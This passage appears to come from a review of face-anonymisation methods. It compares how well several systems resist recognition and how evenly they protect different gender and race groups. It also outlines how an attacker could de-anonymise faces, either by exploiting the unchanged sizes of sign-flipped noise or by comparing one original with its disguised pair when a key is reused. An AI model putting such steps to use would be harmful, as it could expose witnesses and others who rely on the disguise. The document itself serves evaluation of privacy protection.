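ArcFace could no longer match about three in ten of the faces recovered with the right key, although the abstract describes recovery of the identity as exact. Mathematically, reversing the signs twice restores the noise perfectly, but the model takes only 50 steps each way, compresses the picture and has to find the outline of the face again, all of which can introduce errors. A police force that may need the footage as evidence should therefore keep an encrypted copy of the original.

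G2Face did slightly better on recovery with ArcFace, at 76.3%, but it lets anybody recover the face. Another competing method, RiDDLE, recovered almost nobody from the disguised picture alone and 29.9% with additional stored data.

With the new system, a key that was wrong by a single bit recovered nobody. There are about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possible keys, too many to try. But an attacker may not need the key, because reversing the signs of the numbers leaves their sizes unchanged. In the test by Hao and colleagues, the same weakness allowed trained networks to identify most of the scrambled faces. The comparison isn't exact, because here the model redraws the face after the signs change, but an attacker could still run disguised pictures back to noise and train a network on the sizes of the numbers. Labarbarie and colleagues tested wrong keys and ordinary recognisers, but not this attack.

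Using one key for many pictures also looks risky. As the paper describes the system, the key alone determines the signs. Someone with one original photograph and its disguised version could run both back to noise and see which signs differ. They could then probably undo most of the disguise on every other face of the same size and position. An employee who appears in the company's footage could get such a pair by taking a picture from the same camera angle, if they also had access to the original frame. A separate key for every picture would prevent this, but the owner would have to store all the keys safely for as long as the pictures circulate.

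### Does everyone get the same protection?

Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues built FairDeFace to test how well methods of hiding faces work for different groups of people. They ran more than 500 experiments on seven methods, using face datasets balanced by gender and race. The methods included Fawkes, which makes tiny changes to an image to mislead face recognition systems, and DP Snow, which turns random pixels grey.

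In the matching test, ArcFace compared each altered face with the original photograph. In the identification test, the attacker retrained only the last step of the recogniser. The last column of the table comes from the matching test and gives the share of all pairs of groups, such as Black men and Asian women, in which one group's success rate was less than 90% of the other's.

| Method | Pictures processed | Escaped matching | Escaped identification | Pairs of groups with unequal protection |
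|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pixelation | 100% | 93% | 99% | 6% |
| DeepPrivacy2 | 100% | 76% | 96% | 32% |
| DeepPrivacy | 100% | 69.5% | 97% | 30% |
| DP Snow | 100% | 58% | 79% | 58% |
| k-same | 99% | 42% | 94% | 82% |
| CIAGAN | 85% | 39.4% | 91% | 86% |
| Fawkes | 72% | 2% | 37% | 81% |

Pixelation's first place is doubtful because McPherson and colleagues' fully retrained network did much better against it. The other methods' identification scores may be too high for the same reason. Fawkes clearly failed, even against an attacker who had not adapted to it.

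The apparent contradiction in the k-same row arises because an average of similar faces can match everyone whose face went into it. A match therefore shows only that a person belongs to that group, which k-anonymity allows.

The matching scores also depend heavily on the recogniser and its threshold. The version of ArcFace used here found 84% of true matches only at a threshold that also accepted one in ten strangers, so some of its matches with invented faces were probably coincidences. Face++, a commercial recogniser, was better on clear faces and matched far fewer disguised ones. Against Face++, DeepPrivacy2 protected 97% of the people in one collection and 91% in another.

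Most methods protected some groups better than others. Against ArcFace, Black men were among the least protected by Fawkes, k-same, pixelation and DeepPrivacy, and nearly every method protected men less well than women. In one collection, all the methods except CIAGAN gave Asian people weaker protection. Against Face++, however, Asian people were the best protected and white people the worst. A publisher therefore can't call a method fair or unfair to a group without knowing which recogniser an attacker will use.

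The measure of fairness can hide large differences in risk. Suppose a method protects 99% of one group and 96% of another. The ratio is 0.97, so the two groups count as equally protected even at a tolerance of 5%. But people in the second group are four times as likely to be identified. The failure rate is what matters to a witness in hiding, and comparing failure rates would make the most effective methods look less equal.

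Some people get no protection because the software doesn't find their faces. CIAGAN failed to process 15% of the pictures and Fawkes 28%, and both failed more often with Asian women and Black men. If a company runs either program on photographs without checking the output, it may publish the missed faces unaltered.

Replacing faces can also distort a collection of pictures. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues used software to estimate people's attributes before and after DeepPrivacy, DeepPrivacy2 and CIAGAN had replaced their faces. The estimated sex stayed the same for 77% to 84% of people, the race for about half, and the emotion for only 39% to 45%. Some of these changes must be errors by the estimation software. Estimated race changed most often for Black people and least often for white women, so a collection with replaced faces may appear to contain fewer Black people than the original.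 A pedestrian detector trained on such pictures could work less well for the people whose faces changed most.
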